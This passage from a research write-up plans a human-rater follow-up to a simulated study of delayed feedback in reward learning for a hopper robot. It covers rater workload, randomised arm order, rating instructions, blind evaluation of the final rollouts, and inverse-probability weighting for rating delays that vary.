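Simulated raters don't get bored and their ratings don't drift, so the alternating arm and the shortest delay that did harm are worth repeating with human raters. If no delay did harm, the long-delay arm is the one to repeat.

The program can control the delay exactly by pausing the simulator while a person rates, then holding the ratings until the policy reaches the right step. The rater sees the same screen in both arms and needn't know which one is running. Each rater can provide 200 opening ratings that both arms share and 150 later ratings for each arm, a total of 500 ratings that takes about 40 minutes. Ten raters would need under seven hours in total. Each rater should do the arms in random order, because practice could improve the results of the second one.

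Raters also need clear instructions. In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants read a description of bad and good hopping, from falling over at once to several hops in a row, and they could skip any clip they were unsure about. The backflip raters could get similar descriptions for each rating from 1 to 5. If someone skips a clip, the program should offer another from the same part of the video, so that both arms still get 350 ratings. At the end, people who took no part in the training should judge the final rollouts without knowing which arm produced them.

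This version still gives every rating the same delay, but real raters may take longer on difficult clips. Easy clips would then be overrepresented among the ratings received by any given moment. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) corrects for a similar bias in a simpler problem, where a learner repeatedly offers two options and finds out only later which one a person prefers. It weights each received answer by one divided by the probability that it would have arrived by then, so an answer with a 50% chance of arriving counts double. Its theory and experiments don't cover reinforcement learning, which it lists as future work. A hopper experiment with variable delays could test the same weighting if the program records how long each clip waited and how long the rater took.
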